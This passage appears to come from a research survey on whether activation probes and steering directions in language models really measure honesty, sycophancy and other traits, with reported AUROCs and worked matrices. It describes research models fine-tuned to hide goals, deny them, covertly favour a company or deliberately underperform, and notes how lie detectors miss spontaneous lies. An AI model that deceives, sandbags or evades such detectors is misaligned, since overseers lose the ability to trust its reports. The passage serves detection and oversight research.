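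Probes trained directly on the test datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contain information that the instruction-based directions miss. Choosing a narrower kind of deception makes a probe more useful but doesn't separate deception from compliance, because the training label is still the instruction.

### Lies that nobody requested

If a model lies without being instructed to, a probe cannot detect the lie from the instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others only gave it a reason to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so. At layer 35, the mean-difference directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and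 0.44 for omission, both well above the 0.1 expected by chance at an effective dimension of 100.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous lies to instructed ones than the reverse. Those trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed lies. The best probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. When the task was to name the kind of deception, probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels kept the probe from relying on details of the setting. Aliasing could also explain the difference, since a probe trained on instructed lies can rely on the instruction, which is missing from the spontaneous cases. The transfer from spontaneous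 to instructed lies is therefore the stronger convergent evidence.

A detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows a larger gap. Its AUROC for separating lies from truthful replies was 0.90 to 1.00 when the lies were prompted, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when they were spontaneous. At the threshold chosen for use, the detector caught 9% of the spontaneous lies of an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those of a 70-billion-parameter one. The missed lies were also subtler, so the lack of an instruction to lie may not be the only cause of the gap.

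Lies that come from training are also difficult to test. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might come to believe it or might produce the sentence by reflex, and in either case a lie detector should not respond. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states what they are hiding, such as a belief that the user is female, while their replies deny it. The median balanced accuracy of the instruction-based probe (the mean of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. For a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The AUROCs of both probes fell less, to 0.75, so badly placed thresholds caused part of the drop.

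### Falsehoods that the transcript cannot reveal

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven kinds of these fine-tuned models. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the context shows whether the model's last statement is false. Most of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Honest and dishonest answers each include both "yes" and "no", so neither an earlier lie nor the final word reveals the label on its own.

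They then tested the probes on falsehoods that can be identified only with knowledge of the model. In one test, two fine-tuned models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts were structurally identical, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Neither denial disobeys the prompt, so obedience cannot explain the difference. The probe may still be responding to a topic on which one model had been trained heavily.

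Another of their models provides a partial check. It steers customers towards one cloud company and hides this, but only if the prompt marks the customer as an enterprise user. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on denials to enterprise users and 0.75 on denials to free users, although both came from the same weights and concerned the same goal. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. Familiarity with the topic is therefore not enough to set off the probe.

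Other results are less clear. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the last model may not believe it has the goal unless it sees an example of its own behaviour, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included one. In another test, hints pushed models to change their answers to exam questions. The replies classed as deceptive were those that followed the hint, so a probe for hint-following would also have scored well. Comparing the probabilities of the model's "yes" and "no" to a question about its truthfulness worked about as well as the probe for hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The main probe was a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, so its success does not show that a single direction measures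 honesty.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Refusal and harmfulness are similarly hard to tell apart, because a well-behaved model refuses exactly the requests that are harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated them by including the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt grouped by whether the model would refuse.

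Zhao and colleagues also steered the model while asking it whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Recognising harm is therefore distinguishable from refusing, so it is reasonable to look for the same separation between honesty and obedience.

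### A design that separates the candidates

The equivalent test for honesty uses equal numbers of examples from each of the four rows in the table at the start of the section. The AUROCs below are the ones expected from scores that follow only one of the candidates.

| What the score follows | True against false replies, prompt asks for the truth | True against false replies, prompt asks for a lie | Truth prompts against lie prompts, all replies true |
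|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the reply | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Obedience | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The instruction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The middle column is the decisive test for obedience. The last column identifies scores that respond to the prompt, even if they also rank true and false replies correctly.

A score may also mix the candidates, and AUROC can hide this. Let G_T be the average score of true replies minus that of false ones when the prompt asks for the truth, and G_L the same difference when it asks for a lie. If the effects add up,

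effect of truth = (G_T + G_L) / 2

effect of obedience = (G_T − G_L) / 2

For example, gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 mean that obedience moves the score half as much as truth does.

Disobedient replies are the hardest to collect. Jayabahu suggests having at least 25. If a model obeys a share p of requests to lie, getting 25 disobedient replies requires 25/(1 − p) requests, which is 500 at 95% obedience and 2,500 at 99%. One Qwen model obeyed all 1,490 requests to lie, so for such a model researchers must insert the disobedient replies themselves.

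Von Klinski and colleagues separated honesty from compliance in their training data. For example, they told the model always to answer "No", asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, and inserted both "Yes" and "No" as replies. A probe trained on these examples, together with plain and negated facts, scored 1.000 on the compliance test. They also tested the probe on true and false answers under the same prompt for a character who believes falsehoods, such as a flat-earther. It scored 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe.

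With inserted replies, an apparent effect of obedience could be an effect of probability, because the model assigned more than 99% of the probability to the obedient answer. Natural disobedient replies, where they exist, help to check this. A probe can also pass the known tests and still fail elsewhere. With a newer Gemma model, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for neighbour concepts but had an AUROC of 0.171 on the characters' answers.

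The four rows still cannot separate honesty from truth if the model knows every answer, since each false reply is then also a lie. Two further groups of replies would help:

- **Sincere errors**, meaning false replies that the model also gives under a neutral prompt with no reason to lie. An honesty score should treat them like true replies, and a truth score like lies.
- **Requested fiction**, in which false sentences deceive nobody. An honesty score that flags them is measuring something broader than dishonesty, such as invention or departure from fact.

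## When directions for different behaviours share one good-versus-bad axis

Tests for neighbouring concepts check one rival concept at a time, but a general good-versus-bad axis is a rival for almost every behaviour that safety researchers study. People disapprove of dishonesty, sycophancy, cruelty and power-seeking, and a well-trained assistant avoids them all. If the direction for each behaviour mostly represented "bad", or merely "unlike the assistant", the directions would agree with one another, and each would detect and steer the other behaviours. This could also explain part of the agreement between misalignment directions from different fine-tuned models.

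### What a shared axis does to the usual tests

Suppose there is one shared axis s and, for each behaviour i, an axis eᵢ of its own. All of these have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The direction for behaviour i is

uᵢ = 0.8s + 0.6eᵢ

Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Subtracting each direction's component along s leaves 0.6eᵢ, and the cosine between any two of these remainders is 0.

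Suppose that text showing behaviour i lies three units from ordinary text along uᵢ, with noise of standard deviation 1 along every axis. The table gives the AUROC of three scores for detecting sycophantic text.

| Score | Against ordinary text | Against cruel text |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy direction | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Shared axis alone | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy direction without the shared axis | 0.90 | 0.90 |

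Against ordinary text, which is the usual test, a pure badness detector beats the only score that is specific to sycophancy.

In practice the shared axis s is unknown, so researchers estimate it by averaging the directions. In this model, removing the average of k directions leaves remainders with a cosine of −1/(k − 1), which is −0.04 for 24 directions but −0.5 for three. A study of three behaviours would therefore find negative cosines that come only from removing the average. Estimating the axis from a separate set of behaviours avoids this. With ten such behaviours, the remainders have a cosine of 0.09, because removing the estimated axis leaves a little of s in them.

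Principal components are also easy to misread. If we run PCA on 24 raw directions of this form, the first component explains about two thirds of their squared length. If we centre the directions first by subtracting their mean, we remove the shared axis and no component stands out.

Directions can share an axis without sharing a concept. Researchers often compute several directions by subtracting the same baseline, such as the original model's activations or those for a neutral prompt. Unrelated points in a high-dimensional space tend to be roughly the same distance apart. If this holds for the baseline and the activations for two behaviours, the three points form a roughly equilateral triangle. The two directions then meet at about 60 degrees, a cosine of about 0.5, only because they share a baseline.

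### One axis for "good" and "true"

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that models judge value and truth along a single axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the first principal component of the activations at the last token of the prompt. They did the same for two other tasks, labelling 80 words as positive or negative and judging claims about alphabetical order, such as that "a" comes before "b", as right or wrong.

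Scores on the value axis correlated at 0.964 with scores on the word axis and at 0.995 with scores on the alphabet axis. Each correlation is between two scores on the same items, so it is a covariance-weighted cosine between the two axis vectors. The unweighted similarities were lower, at 0.556 and 0.640 respectively.

Suppose v is the first principal component of the test items, and another axis w has a cosine of c with it. Their scores correlate at

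c / √(c² + (1 − c²)r)

where r is the variance of the activations along the rest of w, divided by their variance along v. If r is 0.01, a cosine of only 0.2 gives a correlation of 0.90. The near-perfect correlations therefore show mainly that the items in each task differ along one dominant axis, and that the value axis has a fair-sized component along it.

That dominant axis could simply represent the answer the model is about to give. Every task asks the model to accept or reject something, and the researchers read the activation just before it replies. Gemma-2 9B judged only 51% of the alphabet claims correctly, and its alphabet axis predicted its own answers with an AUROC of 1.000 but the correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.706. The axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones in seven of the eight models. The exception was the largest, a 72-billion-parameter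 Qwen, where the AUROC was 0.938 for the model's own answers and 0.999 for the correct ones.

The axis isn't tied to particular answer words. The value task used the letters A and B, and a version with ratings from 0 to 9 gave a similar axis. Steering along the axis changed how the model labelled news headlines as M or N. It also changed the model's stance when a prompt with no fixed answers asked it to "critically evaluate" a claim, such as that aliens have visited Earth. An axis for accepting or rejecting a claim would explain all of these results, and Lu and colleagues include "assent" in their name for it.

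These data cannot show that "good" and "true" coincide, because the single words have no truth value and the alphabet claims are neither good nor bad. A better test would include true statements about bad things, such as "Smallpox killed millions of people", and false statements about good ones, such as "Nobody has ever gone hungry". It would also ask both whether each statement is true and whether it is false. Switching the question would reverse a score that follows the yes-or-no answer, but not one that follows truth or goodness.

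### Five agent traits and one decision

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) looked for separate directions for five traits of AI agents. Yap trained a probe for each trait on SAE latents in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, then combined the SAE's decoder vectors in proportion to the probe's weights to get a steering vector. The steered model worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap used one measure of behaviour for each trait. The table compares, in standard deviations, each vector's effect on the measure for its trait with its largest effect on any of the other four measures.

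| Steering vector | Effect on its own measure | Largest effect on another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 (tool use) |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 (autonomy), −0.68 (deference) |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 (autonomy), −1.29 (deference) |
| Risk | 0.40 | 1.29 (autonomy), −1.29 (deference) |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.75 (tool use) |

No vector had its largest effect on the measure of its own trait. Yap concludes that one agency axis, running from acting independently to deferring to the user, dominates all five traits.

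Several of these numbers follow from how Yap built the measures. The model counts as autonomous if it never asks the user a question and as deferent if it asks at least one, so each measure determines the other. The persistence and risk vectors produced the largest effects, 1.29, but by Yap's account they suppressed questions at this strength without adding other actions. A model that uses no tools asks no questions, so it scores as fully autonomous. The risk measure is the share of tool calls that run code or write files. The unsteered model made almost none of these calls, so that measure had almost no room to fall.

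The deference vector lowered measured deference. Yap's prompts defined deference as following instructions literally and holding back challenges and suggestions, which a model can do without asking anything.

Other results show differences between the traits. After autonomy steering, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code, while after tool-use steering 88% were web searches. The cosines between the vectors were at most 0.086. Most pairs came from different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret, but the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer and had a cosine of −0.065. The traits may therefore overlap in behaviour without sharing a direction. If so, removing a shared axis from the vectors would barely change the table. The overlap is also about whether to act or ask, which is neither good nor bad in itself.

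All 35 steered conditions used one of the five trait vectors, so the experiment doesn't show what steering with a random vector would do. This matters because vectors that weren't built for a behaviour can still change it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. These vectors came from a general library and had cosines below 0.17 with a purpose-built sycophancy vector, but on average they achieved 68% of that vector's reduction in sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

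In Gemma, random vectors of the same strength had almost no effect. In Qwen, they also reduced sycophancy on average, and the role vectors reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more. Part of the 98% may therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

### Drift away from the starting model

When a model is fine-tuned on different traits, the resulting trait directions can share a component that has little to do with any of the traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits. To get a direction for each trait, they averaged the change in activations from the original model over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between pairs of directions were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, and a shift common to all 24 made up about half the length of each direction.

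If this drift were hiding a good-versus-bad axis, removing the drift should leave opposite traits pointing in opposite directions. Hunter and colleagues found that, after the removal, pairs such as caring about humans and acquiring resources were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). All 24 directions subtract the same original model, which alone would make their cosines positive. The copies also shared whatever their training data had in common, such as a question-and-answer format.

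Their main experiment measured behaviour instead of activations, in three newer models. They also fine-tuned on data designed to elicit no particular trait, a control that most studies of trait directions lack. Training Qwen3.5-9B on a trait, whichever it was, tended to make the model claim sentience more, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less concern for the user. The neutral data shifted these three behaviours in the same direction, but at most a third as much. Across the 24 traits, the drift closely matched the difference between this model and its base version (rank correlation 0.88), as if fine-tuning undid part of the training that had made it an assistant.

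Training on admirable traits also caused this drift toward fewer refusals and less care for the user. Training the models to be cooperative made them more punitive and more compliant with harmful requests, the opposite of what a single good-versus-bad axis predicts. Someone who fine-tuned only on bad traits could easily mistake the drift for a badness axis, because fewer refusals and less care for the user look bad.

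Prompting a model to play characters also produces a common axis. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles and averaged the activations over each role's answers. The first principal component of the role vectors had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default assistant was at the extreme of this component but mid-range on the next nine. A bard is not morally worse than a reviewer, so the component seems to measure distance from the assistant rather than badness.

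The personas also varied in other ways, and explaining 70% of the variance among the role vectors took 4 to 19 components, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a single axis of character, but the analysis could not detect a component shared by all the roles, because the researchers subtracted the average role vector before running PCA. They repeated the analysis with 240 traits and again found few dimensions. The first component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. That axis mixes how far a persona departs from the assistant with how much people disapprove of its traits, and roles such as the bard help to separate the two.

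### More than one kind of good

Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (1968) found that people's impressions of character have two good-versus-bad axes, one social and one intellectual. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found much the same in Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a mean-difference direction for each of 385 trait scales, such as joyful to miserable. The first principal component of these directions explained 37% of their variance and mostly concerned competence, with scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant. The second explained 22% and concerned warmth. Directions for laziness and cruelty could therefore both be "bad" in this space, laziness on competence and cruelty on warmth, and have little in common.

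Geng and colleagues also compared the model with volunteers' ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. For every pair of scales, they measured how similar the model's two directions were and how strongly the two ratings correlated across characters. These two measures correlated at 0.77. Some of the agreement may come from the prompts, which told the model to be a named character known for the trait. If people see that character as both cruel and cold, for example, the direction for cruelty will also include some coldness. On a set of 220 scales, the correlation was 0.78 with these prompts and 0.64 with prompts that named only the trait. The overlap between trait directions therefore largely follows how people think traits go together.

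Research on emotions has found a clearer single axis. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from short stories. At the best layer, the first principal component had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings of the emotions' pleasantness in one open model and 0.83 in another, similar to the 0.81 reported earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the axis varied across layers. In one model it was absent from the first half of the layers, and in the other it peaked early and then largely vanished. Pleasantness directions from different layers often had low cosine similarity, so an axis estimated at one layer may be the wrong one to remove at another.

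Much of the work on character traits uses the *Persona Vectors* method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), which subtracts the mean activation under prompts that suppress a trait from the mean under prompts that elicit it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied this method to the two poles of each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. They describe the ten vectors as approximately orthogonal, apart from opposite poles, which had strongly negative cosines. The vectors for nervous and careless had a positive cosine, which is consistent with a shared badness axis. But Feng and colleagues single out this pair as unexpected, which suggests that undesirable traits did not generally align. They attribute the overlap to texts in which anxious people also pay less attention.

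### Forms of sycophancy that come apart

If these directions captured only badness, different forms of one bad behaviour should have the same direction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user, using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model knew. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two agreement directions fell from about 0.99 in early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer.

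The separation between the two kinds of agreement could come from a truth signal. Let A be the effect of agreeing on the activation and T the effect of giving a correct reply, and suppose the two are perpendicular. If all four combinations of agreement and correctness are equally common, the direction for agreeing with false claims is proportional to A − T, and the one for agreeing with true claims to A + T. Their cosine is

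(‖A‖² − ‖T‖²) / (‖A‖² + ‖T‖²)

If a model represents genuine agreement as A + T and sycophantic agreement as A − T, where A is an agreement vector and T is a truth vector orthogonal to it, the model would have no separate representation of sycophantic agreement, only agreement combined with falsehood. The cosine between the two sums is near 1 in layers where the model represents agreement but not yet correctness, and it falls to 0.07 when T is 93% as long as A. That still rules out a single axis, but it makes truth a neighbouring concept to test for.

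Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered with each direction. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average and no other behaviour by more than 1.0. This difference is partly due to the starting rates. Before steering, the model already agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones, so even a direction for agreement in general could have raised only sycophantic agreement.

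They also tested the directions on harder questions, where the model initially endorsed misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, which left more room for change. The direction for sycophantic agreement then changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others, and the direction for genuine agreement 2.9 times as much. Praise is the better example of a separate behaviour, because its direction was nearly perpendicular to the others throughout and a reply can contain praise with or without agreement.

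Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found that three modes of sycophancy shared some components and differed in others. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to be sycophantic out of warmth, out of a wish for approval, or to avoid conflict in each of 948 situations, and subtracted the activation for a neutral prompt in the same situation. The strongest components of the three modes were nearly parallel, and the modes differed mainly in lower-variance components. Probes still told the modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onward, while a language model that read only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time.

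The three modes have the same neutral baseline, so some of their common axis would appear whatever the prompts contained. Perfect separation is also unsurprising when each mode has its own prompt. A version without persona prompts, in which only the situation suggested a motive, is better evidence. A probe reached 96.7% in that version, but Jain and colleagues point out that it may have picked up regularities in how the situations were written. They did not test whether steering could turn one mode into another.

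### Four explanations and how to separate them

A shared axis could have at least four causes, and several may operate at once. The behaviours may occur together, as cruelty and coldness do in people's ratings of characters, so the overlap is accurate. The prompts may all amount to "be bad", so the directions partly measure that instruction. The model may apply one general representation of good and bad to many subjects. Or the directions may all measure departure from the default assistant or the starting model.

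These explanations predict different cosines between the shared axis and new directions that were not used to estimate it. The table gives the cosine we would expect for each new direction, with the axis oriented so that the original bad behaviours have positive cosines.

| Cause of the shared axis | Harmless oddity, such as talking like a pirate | Admirable trait, such as great patience | Bad behaviour, from examples without instructions | The same, from examples that show no other fault |
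|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviours occur together | About 0 | Below 0 | Above 0 | About 0 |
| The prompts say "be bad" | About 0 | Below 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| General representation of good and bad | About 0 | Below 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Departure from the default | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |

A harmless but odd behaviour is the easiest control to run, and it needs the same prompt template or fine-tuning procedure as the bad behaviours. An admirable trait is a less reliable control, because assistants may already show it strongly. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the unsteered model scored 94 out of 100 for dependability and 91 for compassion, so contrasts with its default behaviour would be weak and noisy.

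Pairs matched on badness can remove the shared part during extraction. Instead of comparing sycophantic replies with good ones, a researcher compares them with replies that are equally bad in another way, such as rude or lazy ones. In the model with 0.8s and 0.6eᵢ, the shared axis cancels, but the result now also contains the reverse of the comparison behaviour. Its cosine with sycophancy's own axis is

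1 / √(1 + 1/m)

when the comparison set mixes m behaviours equally. This is 0.71 for one behaviour, 0.89 for four and 0.95 for nine. People should rate how bad the replies are, since a language model's judgement of badness might depend on the same axis.

When the directions already exist, the alternative is to remove the shared axis and test again. Vennemeyer and colleagues similarly removed the subspace of each behaviour in turn. In the later layers, detection of a behaviour fell to chance only when they removed its own subspace. For a shared axis, the most useful measure is the AUROC against equally bad text, before and after removal. In the first table of this section, it rises from 0.78 to 0.90, while the AUROC against ordinary text falls from 0.98 to 0.90. If the AUROC against equally bad text drops to about 0.5, either the direction had little content beyond the shared axis or the removal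 also removed the concept. Removing a random direction is again a useful control. If the behaviours really do occur together, removing the axis also discards accurate information, and a detector for ordinary use may work better with the axis left in.

A cross-trait steering table like Yap's tests whether the overlap affects behaviour. It needs a few additions:

- rows for the shared axis alone, for a harmless trait and for several random directions
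- strengths that give every row the same side effect on unrelated text
- measures that do not count the same event twice and that can both rise and fall from their starting values
- a second version of every row with the shared axis removed

In the simple model, steering along the sycophancy direction changes the score on every other bad behaviour's direction by 64% as much as it changes the sycophancy score. With the shared axis removed, it changes only the sycophancy score. If the table's off-target effects remain after the removal, something other than the shared axis connects the behaviours, perhaps later layers or the way the researcher measured them. If the row for the shared axis alone reproduces most of the other rows, then steering with the different vectors has mostly the same effect, despite their separate names.

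## Putting the evidence in one table

A shared axis raises the agreement between directions for different behaviours as well as between directions for the same behaviour, so anyone who looks at only one kind of agreement will miss it. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske proposed for psychological tests, puts both kinds in one table. Researchers measure each of several concepts by several methods, and the table lists the correlation between every pair of measurements.

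Campbell and Fiske read the table by four rules:

1. Measurements of the same concept by different methods should correlate substantially.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different concepts measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different concepts measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations among the concepts should be the same within each method and across methods.

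The last three rules compare entries with one another, which helps because, as Coston notes, there is no principled threshold for when two different constructs correlate too highly. Even good tests can have modest same-trait correlations. When trainee psychologists rated themselves and their teammates, the two kinds of rating correlated at only 0.31 to 0.46 for the best traits. Most of the published data that Campbell and Fiske collected broke the third rule, as the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty did.

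### From test scores to directions

For directions, texts take the place of test-takers. Every direction is used to score the same texts, and each entry in the table is the correlation between two directions' scores, which equals their covariance-weighted cosine on those texts.

The correlations depend largely on the choice of texts. If the honest replies in the set are exactly the compliant ones, a pure honesty score and a pure compliance score will correlate at 1. If every combination of the concepts is equally common, two pure scores will correlate at 0, so any higher value needs an explanation. Each concept also has to vary over its full range, because a narrow range lowers correlations. None of the texts should come from the data used to find the directions.

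A method is everything in the procedure that could be reused for a different concept: the dataset and its writers, the prompt framing, the extractor, the layer and the token. Two methods should differ in dataset and framing, not only in the extractor. The table needs at least two concepts and two methods, and Campbell and Fiske recommend including concepts that should be unrelated.

### A matrix that passes and one that fails

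Suppose we want to validate an honesty direction, with compliance as the neighbouring concept and positive valence (a cheerful rather than gloomy tone) as a concept that should be unrelated. Method 1 takes the mean difference between system prompts that ask for a concept and prompts that ask for its opposite. Method 2 trains a logistic probe for each concept on human-labelled replies from conversations without such prompts. We then use all six directions to score a new set of texts in which the eight combinations of the three concepts are equally common.

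The numbers in both tables are made up. The values in brackets are reliabilities, and the same-concept correlations are in bold.

| Passes | Honesty 1 | Compliance 1 | Valence 1 | Honesty 2 | Compliance 2 | Valence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty 1 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Compliance 1 | 0.35 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Valence 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.90) | | | |
| Honesty 2 | **0.80** | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.90) | | |
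| Compliance 2 | 0.25 | **0.80** | 0.10 | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Valence 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.25 | 0.15 | (0.90) |

The same-concept correlations are 0.80, and no other correlation exceeds 0.35. Honesty has its highest correlation with compliance, and compliance has its lowest with valence, both within each method and across methods.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe an index for this last comparison. Each method gives a list of correlations among the concepts, and the index is the correlation between the two lists. Here the lists are (0.35, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.30, 0.25, 0.15), so the index is 1. This is weak evidence with only three concepts, because two random lists of three numbers have the same order one time in six.

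| Fails | Honesty 1 | Compliance 1 | Valence 1 | Honesty 2 | Compliance 2 | Valence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty 1 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Compliance 1 | 0.65 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Valence 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | (0.90) | | | |
| Honesty 2 | **0.45** | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.90) | | |
| Compliance 2 | 0.20 | **0.45** | 0.20 | 0.65 | (0.90) | |
| Valence 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.45** | 0.65 | 0.65 | (0.90) |

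An honesty score correlates more strongly with a valence score from the same method than with the honesty score from the other method. The correlation of 0.45 between the two honesty directions exceeds the 0.20 between different concepts across methods, and it could pass as convergent evidence if reported alone.

If every score has a variance of 1 and is a sum of independent parts, we can estimate how much of the variance comes from each part. The part common to all six scores contributes 0.20. The concept adds 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, the method adds 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, and the remaining 0.10 is noise. The method therefore accounts for almost twice as much variance as the concept.

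Other failures point to other causes:

| Pattern in the matrix | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Same-concept correlations near 0 | Noisy scores, a method that measures something else, or a concept that is really several | Check reliabilities, then add another method |
| Honesty 1 correlates more with compliance 2 than with honesty 2 | The first honesty direction follows compliance | Edit texts so that only compliance changes |
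| Different concepts correlate highly within each method | A shared template, baseline or labeller | Extract again in a new format |
| Different concepts correlate highly everywhere | A shared axis, or scored texts in which the concepts coincide | Rebalance the texts, then remove the axis |
| Honesty and compliance correlate under one method only | That method's data make them coincide | Add disobedient replies to its data |

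Campbell and Fiske's example of a measure that tracks a neighbouring trait is a test of social intelligence. Its three parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with different kinds of tests of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske also warn that a good matrix separates a trait only from the other traits in the table. So the passing example would not show that the honesty direction differs from, say, a confident tone.

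### Correcting for unreliability

Noise in two scores lowers the correlation between them. If we know each score's reliability, we can estimate the correlation that noise-free versions would have:

corrected r = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

where r_AB is the observed correlation and r_AA and r_BB are the reliabilities. A correlation of 0.60 between scores with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 becomes 0.60 / √0.56 = 0.80.

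The correction multiplies the uncertainty as well as the estimate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how verbose models said they were with how verbose people judged them to be. The correlation was 0.40 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.70), and correcting it gave 0.71. Multiplying the ends of the interval by the same factor gives −0.32 to 1.24, which extends above 1, the largest possible correlation.

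For directions, the conclusion can depend on which reliability estimate is used. In Noël's study of evaluation awareness, directions had a cosine of 0.9995 when only the tasks changed, and 0.37 on average when the framings changed. If we treat these as reliabilities, correcting an observed agreement of 0.30 leaves it at 0.30 with the first figure and raises it to 0.81 with the second. The second correction treats the effects of framing as noise, but someone who uses one direction with one framing gets those effects in full.

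The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. Scores from the same method often share errors, so the formula can overcorrect the entries meant to reveal a method effect. Researchers should correct either every entry or none, because correcting only the same-concept entries would make almost any matrix look better. They should print the uncorrected matrix either way.

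### Matrices from questionnaires and text embeddings

Researchers have computed such matrices for language models' answers to questionnaires. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two questionnaires about the Big Five personality traits. It counted a trait as distinct if its same-trait correlation exceeded the different-trait correlations in its row and column by more than 0.40 on average. Both questionnaires ask a model to describe itself, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

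Contreras gave 25 models 300 statements about typical model behaviour, such as refusing too much, and repeated each one 30 times. The answers formed five highly reliable scales. People and three language models then rated the 25 models' replies to ordinary prompts on the same five qualities. The people's ratings correlated with the language models' ratings at 0.51 on average, but with the 25 models' self-descriptions at only 0.09. The models' rankings on two kinds of questionnaire item, direct statements and short scenarios, were also unrelated (a correlation of −0.07).

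With 25 models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to differ significantly from 0. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.65 are only about one standard error apart, so a study of this size could easily miss the failure in the second table above. Studies of directions can use larger samples because the cases are texts, and a researcher can score thousands of them, but the result then applies only to the model that processed the texts.

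The matrix can also show that a model's answers fail to separate traits. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) used models as stand-ins for survey respondents and computed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which is the typical correlation between items from different scales divided by the typical correlation between items from the same scale. A value near 1 means the two scales are not distinct. For Mistral Large 3, 11 of 12 pairs of scales failed the test, and the highest ratio was 1.02.

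*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) shows how much the choice of statistic matters. It used two text-analysis tools to rate online posts on several psychological scales. Within a post, the two tools' profiles of scores across the scales correlated at 0.71 on average. But for a single scale, their scores correlated at only 0.06 across posts. If both tools rate most posts high on one scale and low on another, the profiles will match even if the tools disagree about which posts are unusual. A matrix for directions should therefore correlate scores across texts, one concept at a time.

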